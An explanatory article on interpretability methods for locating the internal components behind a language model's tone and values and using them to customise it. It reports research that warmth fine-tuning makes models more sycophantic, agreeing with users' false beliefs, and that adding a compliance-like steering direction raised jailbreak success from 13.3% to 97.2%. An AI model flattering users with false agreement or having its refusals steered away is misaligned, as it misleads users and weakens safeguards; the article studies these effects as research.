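# Locating the parts of a language model that control its values, and using them to customise it

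## What customisation changes and what researchers look for inside a model

Customising a language model means adapting a trained model to suit a particular user, organisation or purpose. For example, a bank may want a formal assistant, and a newspaper may want one that describes a tax cut without praising or criticising it. Most customers do this by writing instructions for the model or training it further on examples, neither of which requires knowing how the model works inside. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, have begun to find internal parts that affect a model's tone, moral stance and political framing, and some now customise models by acting on those parts.

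A company wants its assistant to sound warmer, so it rewrites a few thousand logged replies in a friendlier style, keeping the content the same, and trains the model on them. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) describes almost exactly this procedure, applied to five models, from the small open model Llama-8b up to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The models became warmer, but also 7.4 percentage points more likely, on average, to answer factual and medical questions wrongly. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task. When the user's message contained a false belief (a question about the capital of France, followed by "I think the answer is London"), the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Researchers call this readiness to agree with the user sycophancy.

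The company might well not notice, because the warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop by the smallest model on one test. Further training by itself does not seem to be the cause. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, terse style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. In the preprint of the same work, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) instructed two models to be warm instead of training them. The losses were smaller and less consistent, but still reached 14 points when the user stated a false belief.

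The outputs alone do not show why this happens. Perhaps warmth and agreement depend on the same parts of the model, so that strengthening one strengthens the other. Or perhaps the friendly replies in the training data also tended to be agreeable, and training strengthened two separate traits at once. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, raise the same doubt about a related problem. They report that warmth training makes models easier to jailbreak, meaning to trick into producing harmful output, although Ibrahim and colleagues had seen no change in refusals on their own test. Cheung and Yang also test training data in which disagreeable users get warm but de-escalating replies. If warmth and agreement are separate inside the model, a company could keep one and remove the other, provided someone can locate them.

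### What counts as value-relevant behaviour, and how to score it

Value-relevant behaviour is output that expresses a tone, a moral stance, a political framing or a priority among values. This definition concerns text and leaves open whether a model holds values in anything like the way a person does. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines values as behavioural traits that show in what a model writes, such as empathy, honesty or curiosity. Spillover is an unintended change in values or abilities other than those targeted, such as the warm models' wrong answers. Papers also call it entanglement or coupling.

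Many studies take their list of values from research on people. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values has ten: achievement, benevolence, conformity, hedonism, power, security, self-direction, stimulation, tradition and universalism. The theory arranges them in a circle, where neighbours such as benevolence and universalism tend to go together and opposites such as universalism and power tend to conflict. Researchers can use the circle to predict the side effects of customising a model. For example, pushing a model towards power should also move it away from universalism.

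Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed, traces moral judgement to intuitions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty later proposed as a sixth. In American surveys, liberals give most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weigh the intuitions more evenly.

Left-right stance scores place a respondent on a political scale according to which policy statements they agree with. Studies of language models often use the Political Compass Test, a public website since 2001. It turns agreement or disagreement with 62 propositions into two scores from −10 to +10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

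The easiest way to get a score is to give the model such a questionnaire. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents rate how well a description fits them on a six-point scale. Arora and colleagues object that such items assume a respondent with agency and coherent preferences, and it is indeed hard to say what "I enjoy the pleasures of life" would mean coming from a chatbot.

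Questionnaire answers also change with factors unrelated to values. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass Test to eight models, each under 300 combinations of factors such as language, wording and answer format. Most models scored as left-libertarian on average, as earlier studies had found. But the phrasing of the instructions, the language, the answer format, and letting the model reason in free text before it chose an option all shifted the coordinates significantly.

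The test itself also has problems. Its owners keep the scoring rule secret, so Debevc and colleagues submitted 372 random answer sheets to the website and fitted a linear model to the scores. They found that only 18 propositions count towards the economic axis, compared with 43 for the social one. Each economic answer therefore has more than twice the weight of a social one, and random answers produce a noisier economic score. Random answers also average out at the exact centre, so a small model whose answers have nothing to do with the questions can appear moderate.

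Scenario questions avoid some of this. A respondent can rate all ten of Schwartz's values highly on a questionnaire, but has to prioritise one when two of them conflict in a dilemma. Han and colleagues built a set of such dilemmas for that reason. However, researchers have to invent the situations, and the wording of the two options can influence the choice. The choice also shows little about how strongly a value would affect an ordinary reply.

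Users see ordinary replies, so many researchers let the model write freely and have another model rate the text. Arora and colleagues collected 6,360 responses on 212 political issues this way, with a second model listing the values each response expressed. To check the same labelling method on their training data, they showed people 100 examples for each of 15 values. On average, at least one of three annotators saw the labelled value in 77% of cases, but this varied from 99% for violence to 54% for curiosity and 38% for empathy. The researchers suggest that people expect empathy from every assistant and mark it only when a reply is unusually empathetic, which can make changes in tone hard to check with human annotators.

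The rater can also be too similar to the model it rates. In the warmth experiments, GPT-4o scored the answers, including those from a fine-tuned version of itself, though the researchers checked its scores against human ones. Ibrahim and colleagues measured warmth itself more mechanically, using the older model GPT-2 to compare how probable a text is after "The friend said" and after "The stranger said".

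None of these scores is reliable enough on its own. A change that appears in both questionnaire answers and rated free text deserves more trust than a change that appears in only one.

### Black-box adjustment

Black-box adjustment means customising a model by prompting or ordinary fine-tuning, without using knowledge of its internals. Fine-tuning changes those internals, but the customer doesn't examine them.

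A system prompt is text that the operator places before the conversation, for instance "be warm and informal". It needs no training and takes a minute to rewrite, but the model has to process it again with every request, and other text can weaken it. OpenAI likewise warns on its help page that a user's saved memories or instructions during a chat may override or obscure ChatGPT's ready-made personalities. It also states that a personality changes neither ChatGPT's abilities nor its safety rules. Since December 2025, OpenAI has also let users turn ChatGPT's warmth up or down, as Engadget reported in *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Given the experiments on warmth, accuracy figures for each setting would be useful.

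Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on example prompts paired with the desired replies. It adjusts the weights (the numbers that define the model) so that each token of the desired reply becomes more probable given the text before it.

Preference optimisation uses pairs of replies instead, one preferred and one rejected. In its common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), training pushes up this quantity for each pair:

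β × [ log( π(preferred) / π₀(preferred) ) − log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ) ]

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a reply, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to it. Training raises the preferred reply's probability relative to the rejected one's, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Arora and colleagues used this method to train models towards single values. From existing preference data, they kept the pairs in which only one reply expressed the target value, and swapped the labels wherever people had preferred the reply that did not express it.

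Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can carry out either kind of training with far fewer trainable numbers. It freezes a weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + (α/r)BA, where r is the rank of the addition and α is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-4 adapter trains about 33,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.2% as many. But a standard adapter goes into the same kinds of matrices whatever behaviour the customer wants, and nobody first checks where in the model that behaviour arises.

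Google Cloud offers supervised, preference and reinforcement tuning of its Gemini models, but none of these lets a customer read or edit what happens inside the model. It recommends supervised tuning for style or tone in a specific domain and preference tuning for conversational tone, with hundreds to thousands of examples for each. Reinforcement tuning is for tasks with checkable answers. *About preference tuning for Gemini models* advises customers to run supervised tuning on the preferred replies first, then continue with preference tuning on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, using an adapter of size 1 to 16.

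OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning in May 2026 to organisations that had not used it before, and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027. Customers who depend on that service will be left mostly with prompts. Methods that use a model's internals require either public weights or a provider willing to apply the methods for the customer.

### The parts of a transformer

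Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector of numbers for each, called the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta used throughout this literature, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Because the layers only add, the vector at any point is a sum of contributions that researchers can separate.

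Two kinds of unit do the adding. Attention heads, 32 to a layer in this model, copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Through them the word "sad" in a user's message can affect a reply that begins fifty words later. The rest of the layer is a feed-forward block, or MLP, with 14,336 neurons. Each MLP neuron compares the incoming vector with its own input weights and turns the match into a single number, its activation. It then adds a fixed output vector, scaled by that activation:

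Δx = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Δx is what the block adds to the residual stream, the a's are the activations and the w's are the output vectors. (Llama and many other recent models multiply in a second term when they compute each activation, but the sum has the same form.) Since a neuron's output vector is the same for every text, a researcher can tell in advance in which direction the neuron pushes the residual stream.

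It pushes along a direction, which is a particular pattern across all 4,096 entries. Much of the research rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode many concepts roughly as such directions. A value vector is a direction that separates responses expressing a value or trait from responses that do not. The usual form of steering is to multiply a value vector by a chosen strength and add it to the residual stream while the model runs.

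A single neuron is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that gives researchers different units to interpret. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each residual-stream vector from only a few of them. Each entry is called an SAE feature, and researchers name it by looking at the texts that activate it. Those names are interpretations, and a second SAE trained on the same model can learn a different dictionary.

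"Component" covers any internal part that a researcher can single out: a head, a neuron, a direction or an SAE feature.

### A direction, a set of neurons and a circuit

Papers often use similar language to make claims of quite different strength about what they have located. Suppose adding a vector to the residual stream makes replies warmer. The researcher then knows that pushing along that direction affects warmth, but not which parts of the model normally write along it or what causes them to do so.

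A set of neurons partly fills that gap. If a few hundred MLP neurons have output vectors that point along the warmth direction, they are candidates for the source, and researchers can switch them off or train only them. But a list of neurons does not show what activates them or which later layers use their output.

A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that together produce a behaviour. In a hypothetical circuit for warmth, certain heads might carry information about the user's sadness to the point where the reply begins. Particular neurons would respond to that information and write along the warmth direction, and later layers would use the result to make "I'm so sorry" more likely. If someone had traced a real circuit for warmth and another for agreeing with false beliefs, the company from the opening case could see whether the two share parts and where they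 differ.

Few studies trace the full mechanism behind a model's values. Han and colleagues write of value "mechanisms", but they locate a direction for each of Schwartz's values and the neurons whose outputs lie along it. That may be enough for customisation, since someone who wants a warmer assistant can use a direction without knowing where it comes from, but it is a weaker basis for predicting what else will change when they do.

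### What the evidence has to answer

Whether any of this helps a company that wants a different assistant comes down to three questions.

Acting on a model's internals may or may not give as much control as black-box methods such as a system prompt, which takes little effort to write and often works. A value vector that slightly shifts a questionnaire score is therefore of little use to a customer unless it also changes free text at least as much as a one-sentence instruction would.

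Arora and colleagues found that training a model towards one value shifts others too. With black-box methods, a company learns of these side effects by testing afterwards, and will miss any it doesn't test for. Knowing which components control the model's values would be very useful if it let the company predict, before any training, that making the model warmer would also make it agree with users more.

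This approach may not be cheaper than fine-tuning once the cost of locating the components is included, because fine-tuning is already inexpensive. The documentation for Microsoft's older Foundry portal suggests 50 to 100 good examples for a first fine-tuning test and lists prices from $1.70 per million input tokens. To extract their value vectors, Han and colleagues assembled 26,334 user queries, generated responses with and without a value-laden system prompt, and had GPT-4o-mini label them. The vectors are specific to one model, so a new model requires repeating the work, although a provider with many customers on the same model could spread the expense.

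## How components behind a value are located

Most researchers who look for the components behind a value follow roughly the same procedure. They collect responses that express the value and responses that do not, record the model's activations on both, and subtract one average from the other to get a value vector. Then they look for the attention heads and neurons that write along that vector, and switch them off or replace their activations to see whether the behaviour changes. Some researchers also trace the connections between components, but so far mostly for grammar and simple facts, which are much easier to trace than values.

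### Contrasting responses

Ideally, the two sets of responses differ only in the value. For each value, Han and colleagues compared answers that expressed it with answers that did not. They did this once for answers given without a value-laden system prompt and once for answers given with one (a line such as "You value Stimulation"). They call the resulting vectors intrinsic and prompted, respectively. They drew the system prompts from a pool of 500 wordings so that no single phrasing would dominate the prompted vector.

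*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) controls the contrast more tightly to study emotional tone. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write 160 everyday situations, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, and banned words like "happy" and "sad". Llama-3.2-3B then replied to each of the 480 descriptions six times, under instructions to reply in anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. Because the six replies shared a description, the researchers could subtract the average of their activations from each one to remove whatever the model had encoded about the situation itself.

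However, the emotion's name in the instruction did not drop out. The vectors for the six emotions were already perfectly separable after the first layer, where the model can have done little more than copy that word forward. The vectors may therefore partly represent the word "anger" rather than an angry tone. Still, when the researchers removed the instruction and added the vectors to the model, it produced the intended emotion in 91% of held-out cases.

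### From activations to a value vector

The next step is to run the model over each response and record the residual stream at a chosen layer. Averaging over the T tokens of a response r gives one vector per response:

ā(r) = [ a₁(r) + a₂(r) + … + a_T(r) ] / T

The value vector v is then a difference in means:

v = (mean of ā(r) over responses that express the value) − (mean of ā(r) over responses that do not)

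If a model's residual stream had only two entries, and its activations averaged (3, 1) over warm responses and (1, 1) over the others, the value vector for warmth would be the difference, (2, 0). The second entry is zero because both averages have the same value there.

Each layer gives a different vector, so researchers have to choose a layer. Han and colleagues added the vectors back at each layer in turn and kept the layer where questionnaire scores changed most, usually one in the middle of the model.

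In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect of an intrinsic vector depended on which tokens were averaged to make it. A vector from all tokens raised scores on the six-point questionnaire by 1.42. A vector from only the first five tokens of each response lowered them by 0.12, and one from the last five lowered them by 1.34. A researcher who tested only the first or last five tokens would have concluded that this model has no usable direction for values.

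Han and colleagues also trained probes to tell the two sets of activations apart and used the probes' weights as the direction, instead of subtracting means. The probes classified responses very well, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of about 0.95, but they steered worse than the difference in means. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, the probe direction raised scores by 1.72, compared with 2.41 for the difference in means.

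A likely reason is that training a probe favours any feature that reliably separates the sets, even if the difference is tiny. If warm responses always contain slightly more exclamation marks, a probe can put a large weight on that. The difference in means gives each entry only as much weight as the gap between the two averages. Han and colleagues also cite an argument from the researcher Nora Belrose that, among all methods that add one fixed vector, adding the difference in means has the largest guaranteed effect on the concept.

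### Probing the attention heads

The next step is to find the heads and neurons responsible for the vector. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) introduced a popular way to search the heads, with truthfulness as the target. It trained a separate linear probe on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, using four fifths of the data, and tested each probe on the remaining fifth. The probe on the best head was 83.3% accurate, while those on many heads in every layer did no better than chance.

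The remaining steps, as *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) restates them, are to keep the heads with the highest validation accuracy and compute a difference in means in each. Adding these small vectors to the outputs of the chosen heads steers the model.

Picking the best of many heads inflates the winning score. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. Suppose the validation set has 200 answers and no head carries relevant information. Each probe would then score around 50%, give or take 3.5 points, but the best of the 1,024 would still reach about 61% by luck. An accuracy of 83.3% is well above that, but 60% would be very little evidence that a head carries relevant information.

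A good probe score also shows only that the information is present in a head's output. If a head copies "my dog died" forward, a probe on that head will predict a sympathetic reply quite well, whether or not later layers use what was copied. The information may also lie along more than one direction. *Inference-Time Intervention* trained a second probe at right angles to the first, and the second probe also did better than chance.

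Wang and colleagues rank heads by their effects instead. They measure how far the residual stream points along an emotion's direction, set one head's output to zero, and measure again. The heads whose removal causes the largest drop rank highest. This takes more computation than probing, but it at least measures the head's effect on the residual stream.

### Scoring the neurons

Neurons are easier to score, because their output vectors are fixed. Researchers use two scores, and these can disagree.

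One score is the projection of a neuron's output weights onto the value vector, which measures how far the neuron would push along that direction for each unit of activation. The other multiplies this projection by the neuron's actual activation on some text, which gives the neuron's contribution:

projection = w · v / |v|

contribution = a × (w · v / |v|)

In the invented model, the value vector is (2, 0). Dividing it by its length gives (1, 0), so a neuron's projection is its first output weight.

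| Neuron | Output weights | Projection | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| B | (−0.2, 0.8) | −0.2 | 3 | −0.6 |
| C | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Neuron A ranks first either way, but B and C swap places when the neurons are ranked by the size of their contributions. C is fairly well aligned with the warmth direction but barely active on these texts. B points slightly against the direction but is very active, so it subtracts 0.6. Together, the three neurons add a net 1.25 along the direction.

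Han and colleagues use the projection. They have two vectors per value, so they project onto the plane that contains both. This needs no text beyond what was used to make the vectors, and it finds neurons like C that a different prompt might activate. It also selects neurons that do nothing relevant in practice. They kept many neurons in their main analysis, the top 15%. When they had a language model describe what activates the selected neurons, only 8.7% had a recognisable connection to values even under a strict 1% cut-off, and 5.0% under a loose 30% one.

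Wang and colleagues use each neuron's contribution, averaged over replies that expressed the emotion. This ties the score to what the model actually did, but a neuron can score highly without explaining why warm and cold responses differ. If neuron A's activation is 2 on both, for example, it adds 1.8 to both and still ranks first. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) avoids this by measuring how much each neuron's contribution to a toxicity direction, averaged over 20 generated tokens, changes between the model before preference training and the model after it. The same comparison could be made between warm and cold responses to find the source of warmth.

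Neither score includes indirect effects. For example, a neuron in layer 5 might add nothing along the warmth direction but activate fifty neurons in layer 12 that do add something along it.

### Ablation and patching

The methods above yield candidates, which researchers test by intervening on them. The simplest intervention is ablation, which sets a component's activation to zero or to its average over many texts. The average is usually better because zero has no special meaning for most components. If a neuron's activation is normally around 3, for example, the later layers never learned to handle a 0 from it.

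Wang and colleagues zeroed their top-ranked neurons in every layer. The emotion score fell sharply with the first two to four neurons per layer and then hardly changed, even at 128. Zeroing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. However, some drop was close to guaranteed, because the researchers chose the neurons for how much they add along the emotion direction, and the emotion score measures position along that same direction. Ratings of the generated replies are a better test of whether a few neurons are mainly responsible for the emotion.

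Activation patching is more precise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a question about a landmark:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
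4. See how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for every component of interest.

Ablation disrupts everything a component does, while patching changes only the information that differs between the two prompts. Here that is the landmark, so patching preserves the information that the sentence is in English and concerns a location.

The model shows the behaviour in the clean run but not in the corrupted run. Copying a component's activations from the clean run into the corrupted one, called denoising, tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying them the other way, called noising, tests whether the model needs the component to maintain the behaviour.

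Noising and denoising can give opposite results. For example, a warm reply might require two heads, one that carries the user's sadness forward and one that carries an instruction to be kind. Noising either head would break the behaviour, so noising would find both. Denoising either one alone would do nothing, since the other would still be missing. If either head were enough by itself, denoising would find both and noising would find neither, because the remaining head would still produce the warm reply.

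Real models have this kind of redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that take over when researchers disable the usual ones. In one study they cite, compensation offset about 70% of the loss, so an important head can look less than a third as important as it is.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the score, or how the corrupted run is produced, can change which components seem important. Its experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. The authors suspected that some corruption methods push a model so far from normal operation that the results are unreliable.

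### SAE features as a search tool

Probes and value vectors find only what the researcher already had a label for. If a company's warm replies also contain more flattery, a warmth vector will include flattery without anyone noticing. Sparse autoencoders offer a way to break activations into parts without naming the parts in advance. An SAE rewrites an activation x as

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + b + ε

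where the d's are the learned directions, the f's are the feature activations (nearly all of them zero on a given token), b is a constant and ε is the error, the part that the SAE fails to rebuild. The dictionary is much larger than the vector it describes, by a factor of 8 for one widely used set and often 32 or more.

A researcher can run the SAE on warm and cold responses and list the features that are more active on the warm ones. The texts that activate a feature and the tokens it makes more likely both help to show what it represents. A list with separate entries for sympathy, exclamation marks and praise for the user would be far more informative than a single vector.

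An active feature may have no effect on the output. Features that do affect it are often spread over many layers, so a list of features from one layer gives little idea of how they work together.

### Joining components into a circuit

To build a circuit, researchers need the effect of every component on the output, and then the effect of components on each other. Patching would give both, but Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, and each would need its own run. Attribution estimates all the effects at once:

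effect ≈ (activation in the other run − activation in this run) × gradient

The gradient measures how fast the output score changes when a component's activation changes slightly. If a feature's activation would rise from 0.5 to 2 and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which is also used in training, give this estimate for every component.

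The estimate assumes that the score changes in a straight line between the two activations, which is often wrong, so a method called integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between them. To estimate the effect of a connection, the researcher repeats the calculation with a later component's activation in place of the output score. The researcher then drops the components and connections whose estimated effects fall below a threshold, and those that remain form a graph.

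Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this with SAE features. Their main test was subject-verb agreement: after "The keys on the cabinet", does the model prefer "are" to "is"? They judged each circuit by its faithfulness, which compares the model's score when everything outside the circuit is ablated with its normal score:

faithfulness = (score with only the circuit − score with everything ablated) / (normal score − score with everything ablated)

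A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. The complementary test ablates only the circuit, which should bring the score close to 0.

About 100 features explained most of the behaviour in the very small model Pythia-70M, and about 500 did in Google's Gemma-2-2B. To explain half of it with neurons, the researchers needed roughly 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. They could also interpret the features. For phrases like "The girl that the teachers see", some features detect whether the subject is singular, others detect where the inserted clause ends, and later ones promote the matching verb form.

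These results have large caveats. The researchers left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation because early layers mostly process specific words. They also counted SAE errors as parts of the circuit, and removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Nobody can interpret these errors, so part of the explanation is missing.

The editing experiment is more interesting for customisation. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so it learned to classify by gender. They then traced its circuit in Pythia-70M, examined all 67 features, and switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy at identifying profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and accuracy at identifying gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.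 Retraining the final layer on the same biased data raised profession accuracy to 93.1%, as good as training on balanced data.

Ablating random features had no effect. In Gemma-2-2B the edit alone was less successful, with 76.0% on profession, but retraining brought it to 95.0%.

A company could use the same approach to keep a chatbot's warmth and remove its agreement with false beliefs, even if the two always occur together in the training data. Someone would have to recognise the agreement features, and a chatbot's tone is much harder to trace than the output of a classifier with two possible answers.

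### Tracing circuits on ordinary neurons

SAEs take a lot of compute to train, and a customer's model may not have any. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute that SAEs are necessary, although neurons did much worse in the comparison above. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they traced subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B and found that circuits made of MLP neurons were as small as those made of SAE features. About 100 to 200 neurons were enough to control the behaviour.

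Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a neuron. Earlier comparisons used the entries of an MLP block's output vector, which mix the contributions of the block's neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues used the activations before this mixing, and that change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

A different attribution method, RelP, closed the remaining gap. It computes gradients through a copy of the model in which simple linear steps replace the nonlinear ones, and it needs one backward pass instead of the ten needed by the paper's version of integrated gradients. All the final tests used the original model. About 200 neurons selected with RelP reached nearly perfect faithfulness on held-out sentences, and ablating them removed nearly all of the behaviour.

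The connections were harder to narrow down. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed around 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness. A graph of that size is too large for anyone to read, which they list as a limitation.

They also traced how the model answers a two-step question, which asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Attribution selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. The group for the general idea of a state had no effect on the top answer. On most of their 50 questions, changing the activation of one neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

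So SAEs do not seem necessary for finding a small set of components that matter, though they may still be necessary for understanding those components. Human raters found the features that Marks and colleagues used much easier to interpret than the neurons, and the biography experiment failed with neurons because hardly any made sense to the person choosing which to remove. In the Dallas example, an automatic system wrote the neuron descriptions, and the researchers still had to discard nine tenths of the circuit to get a clear picture.

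Other researchers use transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes free software that builds transcoder circuits from a single prompt, for models of up to 14 billion parameters. The software freezes the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one), which makes the connection strengths exact for that prompt. However, the resulting graph often doesn't show why a head attended where it did. This could be a serious omission for warmth, which may depend heavily on heads picking out the sad part of a message.

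A component with a high attribution score does not necessarily control the model's output. In *WASD*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) held fixed the top three components from circuit-tracing graphs on a sentiment task and altered the prompts slightly. Gemma-2-2B kept its original answer only 46% of the time. Their method adds components one at a time until the model gives the same answer on at least 90% of the altered prompts, then removes any that aren't needed. It reached 92% with an average of 1.5 components.

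That result is weak evidence about how the model normally reaches its answer, because the method holds each component at 6.5 times the highest activation observed for it. At that strength, a component can probably force an answer that it would barely influence in normal use. The method may still suit someone who only wants to control the model's answers.

### Why values are harder to trace than grammar

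All of the attribution methods need a score for the behaviour being studied, such as the model's preference for "are" over "is" in subject-verb agreement. Hanna and colleagues say explicitly that the behaviour must be expressible as a single next-token prediction. Marks and colleagues traced thousands of circuits automatically, but these too are for behaviours such as continuing a numbered list.

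No single token indicates warmth. Warm and cold replies to someone whose dog has died could both start with "I'm", "Oh", "That" or "Losing". If a researcher scored the probability of "sorry", they would trace the circuit for apologising rather than warmth.

One way around this is to use the value vector as the score, as Wang and colleagues do, and look for components that move the residual stream along it. The result can then be no better than the vector. Wang and colleagues estimate how much each layer matters, choose the best-ranked heads and neurons within it, and combine them, 560 in total, into what they call an emotion circuit. It is a set of components rather than a full circuit, because they don't trace which components affect which.

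Another way is to rate whole replies after each intervention. This measures the right thing but is slow. Testing each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads on 100 prompts means generating and rating 102,400 replies, and testing individual neurons this way is infeasible.

Values are also harder to locate because a tone or a political framing builds up over a whole reply, whereas a verb's form is settled at one position. This fits the finding that vectors from a few tokens work badly. Patching assumes that positions in the two runs correspond. "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" line up well enough, but a warm reply and a cold one contain different words almost from the start.

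*reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for studying reward models, which score replies by how much people would prefer them. It avoids two of these difficulties because preference data already pairs a better reply with a worse one, and a reward model gives each reply a single overall score. But it still has to cut the longer reply to the length of the shorter one and copy activations position by position, regardless of which words are there.

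The biggest problem is that the contrast set determines what a researcher can find. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if one prompt mentions Angela Merkel and the other Joe Biden, patching will find components that distinguish the two, but not those that handle political leaders in general, because both prompts need them equally. It is fairly obvious what a pair of prompts holds constant when they concern landmarks or leaders, but usually not when they concern values.

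Han and colleagues' two sets of vectors show how much the choice of contrast can matter. For each of Schwartz's ten values, they subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one. The ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated). If the two contrasts had captured the same thing, the differences would have been only noise.

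This common direction seems to represent compliance with instructions and has little to do with values. Adding it to Llama-3.1-8B raised the success rate of jailbreak prompts on one standard test from 13.3% to 97.2%. This makes sense because when a model is told in its system prompt to express a value, the replies that express it are also the ones that obey. Using only the prompted vector to make a model more benevolent would therefore also make it easier to misuse.

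The company that wants a warmer assistant faces the same problem. If the warm replies in its contrast set also agree with users more often, the vector will contain both warmth and agreement, and any list of neurons derived from it will reflect both. The company could copy Wang and colleagues' matched design and write each reply in a warm and a cold version with identical content, including plenty of replies that tell the user they are wrong. Agreement would then be equal on both sides and cancel out, like the second entry in the invented model. But matching only removes differences that someone has thought of. Warm replies also tend to be longer, and a careful writer could easily balance the agreement and forget the length.

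## Whether a successful edit shows that the right place was found

Suppose the company matches its warm and cold replies carefully, finds 16 attention heads whose outputs separate the two sets, and adds a small vector to each. If the assistant becomes warmer, it is natural to conclude that warmth is located in those heads. Many interpretability papers rely on this kind of inference, taking a behaviour to be located wherever an edit changes it as expected.

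But the edit is evidence that those heads are the right place only if the same change would have been harder to make elsewhere. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this inference on a well-known example where the evidence had looked very strong, and found that it failed.

### Truthfulness in 16 heads

The example was *Inference-Time Intervention*, which probes every attention head for truthfulness and steers the heads whose probes are most accurate. Wang and Veitch repeated it on Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model with 1,024 heads, and steered the 16 with the best probes. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Judge models rated each answer for truth and informativeness, and the main score was the product of the two averages, so a model could not score well by giving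 evasive answers that contain nothing false.

They first used the original method's simple edit, which adds a scaled difference in means to each chosen head's output. They then made the same edit to 16 random sets of 16 heads. The probed heads scored far higher than the random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

The choice of heads and the edit both depend on the same activations, which weakens this evidence even though it includes a control that repeats the intervention on the same number of random components. Where a head's activations differ clearly between true and false answers, a probe does well and the difference in means is a clean vector. Where the probe does badly, the difference in means may be mostly noise, so the edit could fail even if a better vector at the same head would have worked.

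### Finding the best edit for a given place

A fair comparison needs the best possible edit at each place. Wang and Veitch searched for it with preference optimisation, using pairs of a truthful and an untruthful answer to the same question. Their training method, a relative of DPO called IPO, minimises this quantity for each pair:

( log[ π(true) / π₀(true) ] − log[ π(false) / π₀(false) ] − 1/(2τ) )²

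The symbols π and π₀ mean the same as in DPO. The truthful answer should gain on the untruthful one by exactly 1/(2τ). This limit reduces the incentive to change the rest of the model's behaviour. The researchers tried values of τ from 0.1 to 0.5, which set targets from 5 down to 1.

They also had to confine the training to particular heads. An attention layer joins the outputs of its 32 heads into one long vector o and multiplies it by a matrix W, which has a separate block for each head. An ordinary rank-1 LoRA adapter would change W as a whole. Wang and Veitch rewrote the adapter so that its effect splits up by head:

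change in the residual stream = (a · o) × (W₁b₁ + W₂b₂ + … + W₃₂b₃₂)

Each b is a learned vector of 128 numbers added to one head's output, so it plays the same role as the difference in means in the simple edit. Fixing b at zero for all other heads confines the edit to the chosen ones. If only head 7 is chosen, the second bracket reduces to W₇b₇. The term a · o sets the strength, so the strength varies with the text.

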